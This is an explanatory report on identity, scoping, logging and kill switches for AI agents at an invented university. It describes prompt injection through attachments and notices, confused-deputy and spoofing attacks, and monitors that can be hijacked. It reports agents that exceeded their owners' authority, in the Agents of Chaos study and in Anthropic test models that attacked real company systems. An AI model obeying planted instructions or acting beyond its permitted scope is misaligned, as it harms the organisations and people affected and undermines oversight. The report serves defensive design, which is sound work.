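# Identity, scoping, logging and kill switches as shared controls in an institution's AI platform

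## An institution's AI stack and the controls its applications can share

Universities, hospitals, banks and government departments now run many AI applications. Each application is one use of AI with its own purpose, users and owner, such as a chatbot that answers admissions enquiries. Some applications only produce text for a person to read. Others are agents, which choose and take actions through tools over several steps without anyone approving each step. Applications reach models, data and tools through a shared technical layer, the institution's platform. An institution can build some controls into the platform once and let every application use them. The four basic controls establish who is acting (identity), limit what they may do (scoping), record what they did (logging) and stop them (the kill switch).

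Our example is an invented university with 40 AI applications. Its staff use a drafting assistant that acts with each user's own account, so it can open whatever that user can open. A refund agent handles refund requests and may repay fees of up to £200. A public admissions chatbot answers questions from anyone, including people without a university account. The other 37 are mostly simpler tools, such as lecture transcription and library search.

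### From a request to an effect

Suppose a student asks for £140 back after the university cancels a field trip. The sign-in service checks the student's account and passes the student's identity to the refund application. The application is ordinary software that holds the instructions, the screens and the refund rules, and assembles the text for a language model to work on. It sends this text through the model gateway, which carries every application's calls to models, and the model sends text back.

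If the reply is an answer to the student, the application displays it and the exchange ends. But the model behind the refund agent can also reply with a structured request to use a tool, for example to look up the student's payments. The agent's software passes this request to a tool gateway, which stands in front of the finance system, the student records and the mail server. The software adds the result to the model's input, the model replies again, and the loop continues until the model requests a payment of £140. The finance system then makes the payment.

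Until that last call, the agent has only read data. Reading can also do harm if the wrong person sees the result, but the payment is the step that somebody would have to reverse. The tool gateway is therefore the last point where the platform can block it. The model gateway carries the prompts and replies, so it is a good place to catch personal data on its way to an outside supplier, but it cannot monitor what the finance system does afterwards.

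The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other cyber-security agencies, similarly describes an agentic system as a model together with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Each part gives an attacker another way in. The model receives documents and search results in the same text as the university's own instructions, so an attacker can plant commands in them, which is called indirect prompt injection. For example, a command hidden in an attachment to a refund request could reach the model that proposes payments.

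Different parties control different layers. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., OpenAI, 2023) distinguishes the model developer, the system deployer, who builds and operates the larger system, and the user, who gives it a goal. For the refund agent, the university is the deployer and the student is the user. The developer is usually an outside company, so the university has considerable control over tools, data and accounts but little over the model.

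All of this assumes that the traffic goes through the gateways. InfoQ's *Governing AI in the Cloud*, a guide for software architects, calls the gateway a choke point because the institution can audit any request that passes through it, whichever model the request is for. Other monitoring tools record less. A cloud access security broker, which watches traffic between users and outside services, can show that a team called a public AI provider five hundred times in a day, but not what data the team sent. Telemetry from the institution's own clusters doesn't record calls the team makes from laptops. The guide cites Microsoft research in which 71% of employees at UK organisations had used unapproved AI tools at work, so a university that counts 40 applications may have others it doesn't know about.

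### When software chooses its own actions

Institutions have managed accounts, permissions and logs for decades, but agents differ from conventional programs in ways that make them harder to control. A reviewer can read a conventional program's code and list every call it may make. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, point out that no such list exists for an agent, because a model picks the action at the moment of use and composes its details, such as the recipient, amount and wording. They add that an agent may exist only for the length of one task, which is too short for anyone to register it by hand, and that anybody who can call a model's programming interface can create one. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, a company that builds controls for agents, so they have an interest in this diagnosis, though their observation about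 code is easy to confirm independently.

Shavit and colleagues describe a user who does not live in Japan and tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. A conventional shopping script could hardly make that mistake, since nobody would have written an airline purchase into it. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval before any purchase, and the user could have made the purchases themselves. They use the case to show how easily each party can blame the others.

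An agent can cause harm even when its model makes no mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow both. A better understanding of the request would not have helped much. The agent's permissions limit what any prompt, careless or hostile, can make it do.

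Agency in this sense comes in degrees, and Shavit and colleagues decline to draw a sharp line between agents and other AI systems. The admissions chatbot has little agency if it only reads published web pages. The refund agent has much more. The drafting assistant's degree of agency depends on whether it can send messages or only write them, a choice that a project team might make quickly.

### What makes a control a primitive

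A primitive is a basic control that an institution builds into its platform once so that many applications can use it in their safeguards. For example, the refund agent's £200 limit needs a way to recognise the agent, a rule about amounts, and a place where the platform applies the rule. The drafting assistant needs the same three parts with different settings. Three other kinds of safeguard are easily confused with primitives.

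Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* describes a framework in which 37 principles state what a responsible system must achieve, and controls specify how an organisation achieves it. "Safety" is one of the principles, and the controls that implement it include an agent kill switch and a limiter on rate and scope. A sentence in the university's finance manual that caps automatic refunds at £200 is a written policy. It becomes a control when the tool gateway blocks a request for £240. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed reference model for enterprise AI governance, uses "policy drift" for the gap that opens when an institution documents a constraint but never builds it into the running system.

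Another is a check inside one application. The refund team could write "if the amount exceeds £200, refuse" into the agent's own code, and Oswal and Cadeddu regard this as the most common approach in practice. They object that the check then fails along with the agent it constrains, and that the same team edits both, in the same release and under the same deadline. They concede that such checks are simpler, faster and sufficient when the agent's actions are few and fixed, it deals with no outside parties, and nobody will ever need to convince a third party of what it did. Some of the university's 37 lesser applications probably fit that description. The refund agent does not, since auditors and students may both dispute a payment. Whether such checks generally belong in the platform is a separate question, and putting them there has its own drawbacks.

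Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare training a model to training a driver, and controls outside the agent to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. Training makes bad requests rarer, but institutions also need outside controls because, as Shavit and colleagues note, a developer cannot guarantee a model's behaviour to those who deploy it. Even with a flawless model, how much money the refund agent may move would still be a financial decision for the university to make.

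The word "primitive" has no settled meaning in this literature. Oswal and Cadeddu list five primitives: discovery, identity, governance, attestation and supply chain. Their "governance" covers both scoping and the kill switch, and their "attestation" is a demanding form of logging. Discovery (finding agents that nobody registered) and supply chain (knowing what an agent consists of and whether that has changed) are not among the four controls discussed here. Without them, the four controls apply only to agents that come through the platform, and they would apply in the same way to an agent with a corrupted component as to a sound one.

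Each of the four controls addresses one question about an action. In these questions, a principal is any person, service or agent that a system can recognise and give permissions to.

- Identity: which principal is acting, and on whose behalf?
- Kill switch: has an authorised operator ordered this agent to stop?
- Scoping: may this principal take this action, on this data and in this amount, at this time?
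- Logging: what happened, in a form that someone else can later check?

These controls apply to the £140 refund roughly in that order. The agent first obtains a credential, the secret or certificate it uses to prove its identity. When it asks the tool gateway to make the payment, the gateway verifies the credential, checks whether an operator has halted the agent, and compares the request with the agent's scope. If any check fails, the gateway refuses the request. The platform logs the decision either way, and also logs the outcome if the payment goes ahead.

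An operator can trigger the kill switch at any point in this sequence, including between two steps of one task. In the system that Oswal and Cadeddu built, the platform checks the switch on every request, so a halted agent stops at its next action instead of continuing until its credential expires. Stopping the agent does not recover money that has already left the account.

### The reference monitor

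Placing one mechanism between programs and everything they can access is an old idea. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and some of them could write and run their own programs. Guards and locked rooms offered no protection against a malicious user with a legitimate account. Anderson (1972) concluded in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that the defence had to be inside the computer, in whatever controls how programs run.

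The study centres on the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user or program may do. The list can be pictured as a matrix in which each row is a subject, such as a user or a program, and each column is an object, such as a file. The cell where they meet holds the permitted kinds of access (read, write, execute). Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the concept and gave a reason for each.

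1. Always invoked. Every access must go through the mechanism. If some programs may skip it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two demands themselves.
2. Tamper-proof. A user who can alter the mechanism can make it approve anything.
3. Small enough to verify. People must be able to analyse and test it completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

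A commercial system of the time, the GCOS III operating system on a Honeywell computer, met none of the three requirements. The hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the mechanism was not always invoked. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several teams had also already broken into the system, so it was not tamperproof.

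The same demands are a useful test of the university's tool gateway. If the refund agent's code contains a password for the finance system, the agent can make payments without going through the gateway, so the first demand is not met, however good the gateway is. The second is not met if the agent can edit its own permissions, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate wants institutions to prohibit agents from doing so.

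Under the third demand, a second AI model that reviews the first one's planned actions cannot be the reference monitor, because nobody can test a large language model completely. Using such a reviewer is a popular proposal, and the Australian Signals Directorate includes one among its recommended guardrails. It can add a layer of protection, but Shavit and colleagues warn that malicious text that hijacks the first model may also hijack the reviewer when it reads the same text.

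Testing by attack has a similar limit. Anderson observed that when a team of hired intruders fails to break in, the owners learn only that the system's security is unknown. Likewise, if testers spend an afternoon trying to trick the refund agent and fail, the university still does not know whether the agent is secure.

The concept has limits, and some of them matter more for agents than they did in 1972. Anderson stated that it assumes positive identification of all users at all times, so a gateway that cannot distinguish the refund agent from the drafting assistant cannot look up the permissions of either. A matrix cell that reads "may execute payments" is also too coarse, because the university cares about the amount and the payee. And a monitor decides only whether an action is permitted, so if the refund agent pays £140 to a student who never booked the field trip, the payment goes through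 because it is within scope.

### How the controls entered AI governance

The four controls entered AI governance as separate items on longer lists. Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices in 2023, and four of them correspond to the controls here: limits on what an agent may do, a ledger of its actions for the user, a unique identifier for each running agent, and the ability to interrupt it. A deployer could interrupt an agent by ending its operation altogether or by withdrawing only one kind of access, such as its financial credentials. Shavit and colleagues listed open questions for every practice. They also stated that the practices did not cover the hijacking of agents by attackers, which has since become one of the main reasons for wanting these controls.

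Two papers from 2024 developed the parts that concern identity and records. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They thought more information should be collected for riskier activities, partly because records of an agent are often records of its user. They did not recommend immediate adoption.

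*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes assigning an identifier to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with one system. Each ID contains a unique string and a set of attributes, such as the deployer's name or a record of past incidents. Existing labels are too coarse to identify instances. A user account separates one person's activity from another's, but it does not separate a person from the software acting for them, or two agents that work for the same person. The university's drafting assistant has this problem.

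By 2025, Chan and colleagues had grouped these separate items in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* under the name agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape its dealings with the world. They noted that identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them, and that common standards are harder to establish between organisations than within one. This favours a single institution, which can require its own finance system to recognise its agents.

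On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released the guidance on careful adoption, as announced by CISA (2026), the US cyber-security agency. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell developers to build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. They tell operators to check identity and permission on every request at a central policy decision point, the component that decides whether a requested action is permitted, and to run agents where they cannot write to the logs. The guidance uses hypothetical scenarios and gives no measurements of how much harm each control prevents. For now, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Under that advice, an institution would need to justify using the refund agent, because it pays out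 money.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has published guidance that extends the government's technical standard for AI to agents. The agency asks public bodies for controlled shutdown and recovery, including kill switches, a way to restore the last known safe state, and secure decommissioning so that a retired agent does not keep its access. Sure lists agent registries, gateways and identity services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a university may now be able to buy much of what the early papers proposed.

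*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for agents as less mature for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour than for other purposes. Detecting and remedying such behaviour is a large part of why an institution wants logs and kill switches.

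## The identity of agents and of the people they act for

The tool gateway can enforce the refund agent's £200 limit only if it can tell which requests come from that agent. People often confuse four concepts involved here. Identification gives a principal a name, such as "refund-agent". Authentication proves that whoever uses the name is entitled to it. Authority is what the principal may do, either in its own right or by delegation. Accountability means that a named person or team, the accountable owner, answers for what the agent does.

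A system can have some of these without the others. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, gives an example from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. One way of using MCP lets any program register with a server and collect credentials. The server then recognises the program, but nothing links the program to a developer or an organisation, so nobody is accountable for it. A fixed API key, the string of characters that many services accept in place of a password, carries authority but doesn't prove identity. Any person or program that obtains the key can use it, as the US standards institute NIST noted in *Back to the Future* in August 2026.

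When an agent acts for a user, the service has to confirm that the agent's software is genuine, and someone has to authenticate the user and record what the user agreed to delegate. The usual shortcuts authenticate only the agent or only the user.

### What the logs show under three arrangements

Suppose a confidential exam paper is opened while Dr Okafor, a lecturer who is entitled to read it, is using the drafting assistant. The document store's log entry depends on how the assistant signed in.

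| How the assistant signs in | Log entry | What an investigator still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| With Okafor's own account | okafor opened the exam paper | Whether Okafor or the assistant opened it |
| With a service account that several applications share | ai-services opened the exam paper | Which application opened it, and for whom |
| With its own identity, acting for Okafor | drafting-assistant, for okafor, opened the exam paper | Whether Okafor asked for the paper, and why the model requested it |

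The easiest setup is to let an agent borrow its user's account, as the drafting assistant does, but Oswal and Cadeddu observe that every downstream log then records the agent's actions as the user's. Okafor could take the blame for something the assistant did, or blame the assistant for something she did herself. An investigator who found a model call at 10:01 in the model gateway's records might guess from the timing that the assistant was responsible. Even that guess would be impossible if the assistant ran on Okafor's laptop and called a model that the university doesn't monitor. NIST considers this gap most serious in areas such as financial transactions and health information, which need non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can credibly deny an action they took.

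*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations said they could not clearly distinguish human activity from that of AI agents. The true share could be higher if some respondents overestimate how well their logs separate the two.

A service account is an account for software rather than a person. If a dozen applications share one, no lecturer takes the blame for an agent's actions, but the applications can't be told apart. The account also needs every permission that any of the twelve needs, so the library search tool may be able to do whatever the most powerful application can. If one application causes a problem, withdrawing the credential stops all twelve. Koch and Wellbrock conclude that an agent in production should not use a shared service account or permanently use a human identity.

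Giving each agent its own identity shows which agent acted, but the university still has to decide what counts as one agent. If fifty copies of the refund agent run at once under one name, an investigator can't tell which copy made a payment unless the log also includes an identifier for the run. Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* requires that an investigator be able to trace each action to a particular agent and an accountable person, and to find out which model and prompt versions the agent was using.

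Even a detailed log entry can mislead, because it can record which principal's credential was used without showing that someone else was in control. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. Detection is delayed because each log entry correctly names the agent and looks legitimate.

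### Proving which software is running

The university could give the refund agent its own password, but someone would have to store it where the agent can read it. NIST reports that people often leave such secrets unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. Attested workload identity removes the need for a stored secret. A workload is a piece of running software. Attestation here means that the platform certifies what it has observed about the workload, which differs from the term's meaning in Oswal and Cadeddu's list of primitives.

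The best-known version is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for naming workloads and issuing them credentials. SPIRE is software that implements it. For the refund agent, the process runs as follows.

1. Administrators write a rule once. For example, software that comes from the refund agent's approved package and runs under the refund service account on the finance cluster receives the name "refund-agent".
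2. Each machine in the cluster proves to a central SPIRE server that it belongs to the university, for instance with evidence from the cloud provider.
3. The refund agent starts up and asks a small SPIRE process on its machine for an identity. It sends no password and doesn't state a name.
4. The SPIRE process asks the operating system and the cluster what the caller is, where it runs and under which account. The workload cannot choose these properties for itself.
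5. If the properties match the rule, the server signs a certificate that ties the name "refund-agent" to a cryptographic key. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system such credentials expire within minutes, and SPIRE can replace them automatically.
6. The agent connects to the tool gateway over mutual TLS, a form of encrypted connection in which each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching key. The gateway reads the agent's name from the certificate.

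This suits agents that exist for only one task, because nobody has to register each copy. A leaked certificate is also of little use without the key.

The certificate proves that the agent is running approved software, but not that its model is still following legitimate instructions. If a hidden instruction in an attachment hijacks the refund agent's model, the agent still presents the same valid certificate, because the software hasn't changed. South recommends adding the underlying model, its version and its capabilities to the identity, so that a policy can treat a newly changed agent more cautiously. SPIRE also distinguishes only workloads that the platform can identify as separate, so ten agents hosted by one program share an identity unless the program itself separates them.

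The method also depends on control of the machines. Whoever administers the cluster or writes the rules can obtain any identity in it. An agent on a lecturer's laptop is harder to cover. NIST notes that such local deployments make it difficult to keep a central record of agent identities, and suggests running these agents in a tightly controlled container. An outside company has no reason to trust what the university observes on its own machines, so other organisations won't automatically accept the identity.

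### Passing on a user's authority

The certificate establishes that the refund agent is calling, but it doesn't identify the student who wants £140 back. OAuth, the most common standard for giving software limited access to an account without revealing the password, can add the student's identity through an extension called token exchange. A token is a short signed statement that a system can check. When the refund agent needs to look up the student's payments, the exchange has five steps.

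1. The student signs in, and the refund application receives a token that represents the student.
2. The agent proves its own identity to the university's authorisation server, which issues tokens. It submits the student's token as the subject and a token of its own as the actor, and names the system and the permission it wants.
3. The server checks that the student's token is still valid, that this agent may act for students, and that the requested permission is no wider than policy allows.
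4. The server signs a new token that names both parties and sends it to the agent.
5. The agent presents the token to the tool gateway. The gateway checks the signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient, and then reads both names.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "university-sign-in",
  "sub": "student-48213",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" },
  "aud": "tool-gateway",
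  "scope": "payments:read",
  "iat": 1796637600,
  "exp": 1796637900
}
```

The "iss" field names the issuer, and "sub" names the subject, the person whose authority the agent is using. The "act" field names the actor. The token is valid only at the tool gateway ("aud") and only for reading payments ("scope"). The last two fields give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970, and they are five minutes apart.

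Without the "act" field, the agent's request would look to the gateway like a student reading their own payments. South calls this impersonation and considers replacing it with explicit delegation one of the field's main tasks. With both names in the token, the gateway can apply rules to the pair and log both.

Anyone who steals a plain token of this kind can still use it during those five minutes. NIST therefore recommends proof of possession, in which the agent signs each request with its private key and the token works only with that key.

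People also cannot delegate authority they don't have. The student may read their own payment history, so the agent can read it for them. But the student has no right to move the university's money, so the agent needs authority from the finance office to make the payment. The student appears only as the payee. South describes such hybrid agents, which alternate between acting for a user and acting independently. An agent with more authority than its users is also open to the "confused deputy" attack, in which a user manipulates it into doing what the user could not do directly.

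The token shows that the agent was allowed to act for the student, but not that the student wanted a particular action. In conventional software, clicking a button is fairly clear evidence of intent, but an agent has to interpret free text, a scanned invoice or a forwarded email. South describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol addresses this with a signed "intent mandate", which preserves the user's original instruction, and a signed "cart mandate", which records approval of the specific purchase. For a £140 refund, a confirmation screen showing the amount and the account might serve the same purpose.

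An agent that arranges equipment, accounts and benefits for a new employee may still be working weeks after the manager who started it has logged out. South argues that such an agent needs a durable identity of its own and a way to reach a person when it needs fresh approval, for example through a prompt on the manager's phone. But a durable identity is a more valuable target for thieves than a short-lived one.

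### Delegation chains and shared agents

Some agents create other agents. The refund agent might start a sub-agent to read a student's thirty attachments. If the sub-agent uses the refund agent's credential, it can also make payments, and the log cannot separate the two. A second token exchange avoids both problems. The new token permits only reading attachments, and its actor field becomes nested:

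```json
"act": {
  "sub": "attachment-reader",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" }
}
```

The outermost name is the current actor, and the inner name is its caller. Under the token-exchange standard, the receiving system decides access based on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as information only. So if the university wants the attachment reader to work only when the refund agent calls it, the authorisation server has to enforce that rule when it issues the token.

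Narrowing permissions at each step is called scope attenuation. Token exchange does this through a central server, which keeps policy in one place and makes cancellation simpler, but every hand-over then waits for a call to that server. Macaroons and Biscuits are token formats that let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. They are faster for large networks of agents, but South considers quickly cancelling a whole chain of such tokens a largely unsolved problem. A university with a single sign-in service has little reason to accept that drawback.

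The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want institutions to prohibit agents from starting unapproved delegations that lack an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. Stanford University lists delegation among its open issues and suggests that a downstream agent should log both the original user and the agent that called it.

An agent that serves two people at once is harder to represent, because the token can hold only one subject. South imagines a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent acts with the officer's permissions, so it could post salary data that the other members aren't allowed to see. To be safe, the agent should use only documents that everyone in the channel may open. If Okafor may open files A, B and C and a colleague may open B, C and D, an assistant that answers both of them in one channel should use only B and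 C.

South knows of no popular protocol that supports this. An institution can compute the overlap itself with finer-grained access rules, but it must recompute it whenever someone joins, and in a channel of thirty people the overlap may be nearly empty. A simpler option is to give the channel's agent its own identity and a fixed set of documents that every member may see. Similarly, Stanford University's framework requires a new classification when an individual's agent is shared with a team, and it requires agents that serve a department to have their own identity.

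### Suppliers' agents and unproven names

If the supplier of the university's library catalogue adds an agent to its product, the agent runs on the supplier's machines, where the university's SPIRE server cannot observe it. Stanford University gives the example of a Salesforce agent that acts on Stanford data, and wants the identity model to separate what the supplier's platform does for itself from what it does for Stanford. The framework leaves this to the review of each supplier. Microsoft and Okta, among others, now sell identity systems for agents, but South found that these systems work together only to a limited extent. A draft standard would let an agent use a statement from the university's sign-in service to obtain a token for a supplier's system, so the university would keep central control over such connections, but only with suppliers that adopt the standard.

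Identity can also be lost at the last step inside the university. An old finance system may accept only an API key. The tool gateway can check the agent's detailed token and then exchange it for the key, which South regards as a useful bridge to existing systems. But the finance system's log will then show the gateway as the author of every payment. To trace a payment to the agent and the user, the university has to keep the gateway's log and put a shared reference number on each payment. Agents that operate a browser or desktop as a person would are even harder to trace, because they bypass the gateway's tool calls and leave traces that are nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's.

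All of these arrangements assume that somebody checks a credential, but an agent that reads messages may instead accept a name in the text as proof of identity. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes a two-week exercise in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers probed agents connected to email, the chat service Discord and a command line. Each agent had an owner, but other people could write to it too. One researcher who was not an agent's owner asked it to keep a fictional password secret, and later pressed it to delete the email that contained the password. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so with only the researcher's confirmation it reset its entire email set-up on the owner's system and lost access to its mail.

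Identity spoofing also appears among the study's eleven cases, and Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority. The researchers deliberately used a permissive set-up, giving the agents unrestricted command-line access and setting aside the agent framework's advice against letting untrusted people message an agent. The study was designed to find vulnerabilities, so it gives no estimate of how often a well-configured agent would fail.

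The remedy is to establish who is speaking without relying on the model. If a message to the refund agent begins "This is the finance director", the payment should depend on the token that came with the message, however the model interprets the text. Programs can also wrongly trust an identity that another program claims. Oswal and Cadeddu describe an agent framework that forwards the caller's name in a message header and a control system that accepts the header as proof. The agent can then choose whom it claims to act for. They avoid this by using only the identity authenticated by the connection itself.

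### The dispute over personal assistants

Official advice differs on whether an agent like the drafting assistant needs its own identity. Under the May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, each agent should be a distinct principal, with no exception for personal assistants. The guidance also calls for a trusted registry of agents, and for systems to refuse any agent or key that is missing from it. Stanford University likewise requires separate identities for agents that serve a department or face the public. But an "Individual Agent", which works for one person, operates under that person's identity "by design" and has a smaller authorised scope for that reason.

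The agencies are mainly worried about attackers. Someone who takes over an agent that passes for a trusted user can evade audit, and systems that look for unusual behaviour may not detect this because the account's activity appears normal. NIST adds that even without an attacker, an agent in a local user account can take actions that the user neither understood nor agreed to, with all of the user's access.

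Stanford University's case for letting an individual's agent borrow its user's account is that such an agent can affect little. It works on that person's own material, shows its output only to that person, and can damage only what that person can reach. The user is accountable. The framework is also meant to avoid a bottleneck that would hold up ordinary uses of AI, and a personal assistant that needs no new account is easier to approve. Another argument for borrowing is that a borrowed account can never give an agent more access than its owner has, whereas a separate account may receive permissions that are far too wide. The agencies themselves give the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

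The smaller scope is hard to enforce. If the assistant reaches the document store through Okafor's account alone, the store will apply Okafor's permissions, because it has no way to distinguish the assistant from her. The limit then has to be set in the assistant's own settings, or in the controls of whichever approved product she uses. A borrowed account also cannot by itself meet the framework's requirement that every action be traceable to the agent's identity. One person's access can also be very broad, since a university registrar may be able to open every student's record.

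Delegation offers most of what both sides want, because the assistant takes its permissions from the user, as Stanford University intends, and appears in the log under its own name, as the agencies ask. The obstacle has been setting it up for every employee, which is becoming less work. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization*, a product directory, lists a service from the company Aembit that since October 2026 has given each employee's personal agent its own identity tied to the employee, with short-lived credentials. For the university, a borrowed account is defensible while the assistant only drafts text from ordinary documents for a person who reads the result, but becomes hard to defend once the assistant can send messages, change records or open material such as exam papers.

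### NIST's concept paper and its sequel

From 5 February to 2 April 2026, NIST took public comments on how existing identity standards should apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. Several of the paper's questions concern the problems above.

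- What information does an agent's identity need, and should it be fixed or last only for one task?
- What counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how should institutions issue, update and revoke its keys?
- How can an agent prove its authority for a specific action, and how should "on behalf of" cases work?
- How can an institution give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions?
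- How can a record bind an agent's action to the human who authorised it?

They also ask about aggregation, where an agent can combine documents that a user may see individually into something more sensitive than any of them. Somebody then has to decide whether the user may see the combination, because a token that lists permissions for single documents doesn't settle that.

The paper proposes building on OAuth, SPIFFE, MCP and other existing standards. It covers agents inside an enterprise and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, so the project would help the university with its refund agent but not with an applicant's personal agent that contacts the admissions chatbot.

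The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a conference session scheduled for 10 November. In a joint response, two industry coalitions asked for records that clearly separate what a human intended from what an agent carried out, as Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

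In its August post, which drew on the comments, NIST says that agent deployments repeat old mistakes. People share their passwords with agents, issue keys that last too long, grant overly broad access and run agents in local user accounts. NIST also warns against relying too heavily on human approval, since users who see constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. In September NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Booth and three colleagues published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) on 27 October.

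The project is still at an early stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a web page that now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI", summarises the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. The centre still has to draft a project description, and the practice guide promised in the concept paper would follow. In August the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government had no unified way to establish the identity of AI agents across its own agencies, as reported in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

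An institution that deploys agents today has to work from the existing standards. South judges them adequate for an agent that uses several tools inside one organisation while its user is present. This includes the refund agent looking up a student's payments, but not the library supplier's agent or an assistant shared by a whole exam board.

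## Scoping what an agent may reach and do

Once the tool gateway has identified a request as coming from the refund agent, it checks the request against the agent's scope before letting it through. The scope is the data, tools, actions, amounts and times open to that agent. The usual standard for setting a scope is least privilege. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 wording, that every program and user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Least privilege is much harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program, because nobody can list an agent's actions in advance.

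### The dimensions of a scope

If the refund agent's scope were only "may use the finance system", the agent could do anything the system offers. A useful scope limits the agent along several dimensions.

| Dimension | What it limits | Setting for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The records and fields the agent can read | Payments by the student whose request it is handling, but no bursary or health records |
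| Tools | The functions it can call | Read payments, pay a refund, send an email |
| Parameters | The values it can put into a call | Refunds go only to the account that made the original payment |
| Money and rate | How much and how often | £200 per refund and £3,000 per day in total |
| Time | When it can act and how long a permission lasts | Working hours, with 15 minutes for each request |
| Network | The machines its software can connect to | The tool gateway and the model gateway |

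Parameters are the easiest dimension to neglect. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a network rule that lets an agent reach the payments system does not limit which payments the agent makes. The amount and recipient are inside the request, so the platform has to read the request to check them.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a banking test. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and change the standing order for the rent. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the notice to change a different standing order so that it pays the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule based only on tool names has to allow both or refuse both.

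Each of the other dimensions can block actions that another would allow. A limit of £200 per refund would not prevent fifty refunds in an hour, but a limit on the daily total would. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds a limit on how much of a tool's output goes back to the model. When the refund agent looks up a payment, for instance, the gateway could remove the student's home address from the result.

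### Instructions, filters and limits

The university could also write "never refund more than £200" in the agent's prompt. The model would usually comply, but an attacker's planted text could get it to exceed the limit. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios based on the Agents of Chaos incidents. A model failed a scenario if it made the dangerous call even once in five runs. Among the models that completed all eight scenarios, the best refused every attack and the worst refused only three. The most expensive model refused four.

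A content filter examines text for signs of harm or manipulation. Kodathala ran a content-safety classifier on the same eight attacks, and it flagged four. The attacks requested unauthorised actions in ordinary language, and a sentence such as "please send the refund to the account below" contains nothing harmful. Filters can reduce the number of attacks that reach a model, but they assess only the wording, and the university needs to know whether the requester is allowed to have the money sent to that account.

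A scope applies however a request is worded, so the gateway refuses a refund over the limit no matter how good the argument for it is. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) likewise aims for explicit constraints to determine a coding agent's authority, whatever someone has persuaded the model to do.

### Test environments left open to the internet

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' task was to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such incidents. In one, the model attacked a real company that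 shared its name with the fictional target. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Anthropic's earlier post, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner.

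In July Anthropic saw the incidents more as operational failures than as model failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also ignored evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. A more careful model might have stopped by itself, but a closed network, which is the part an institution controls, would have stopped any of them.

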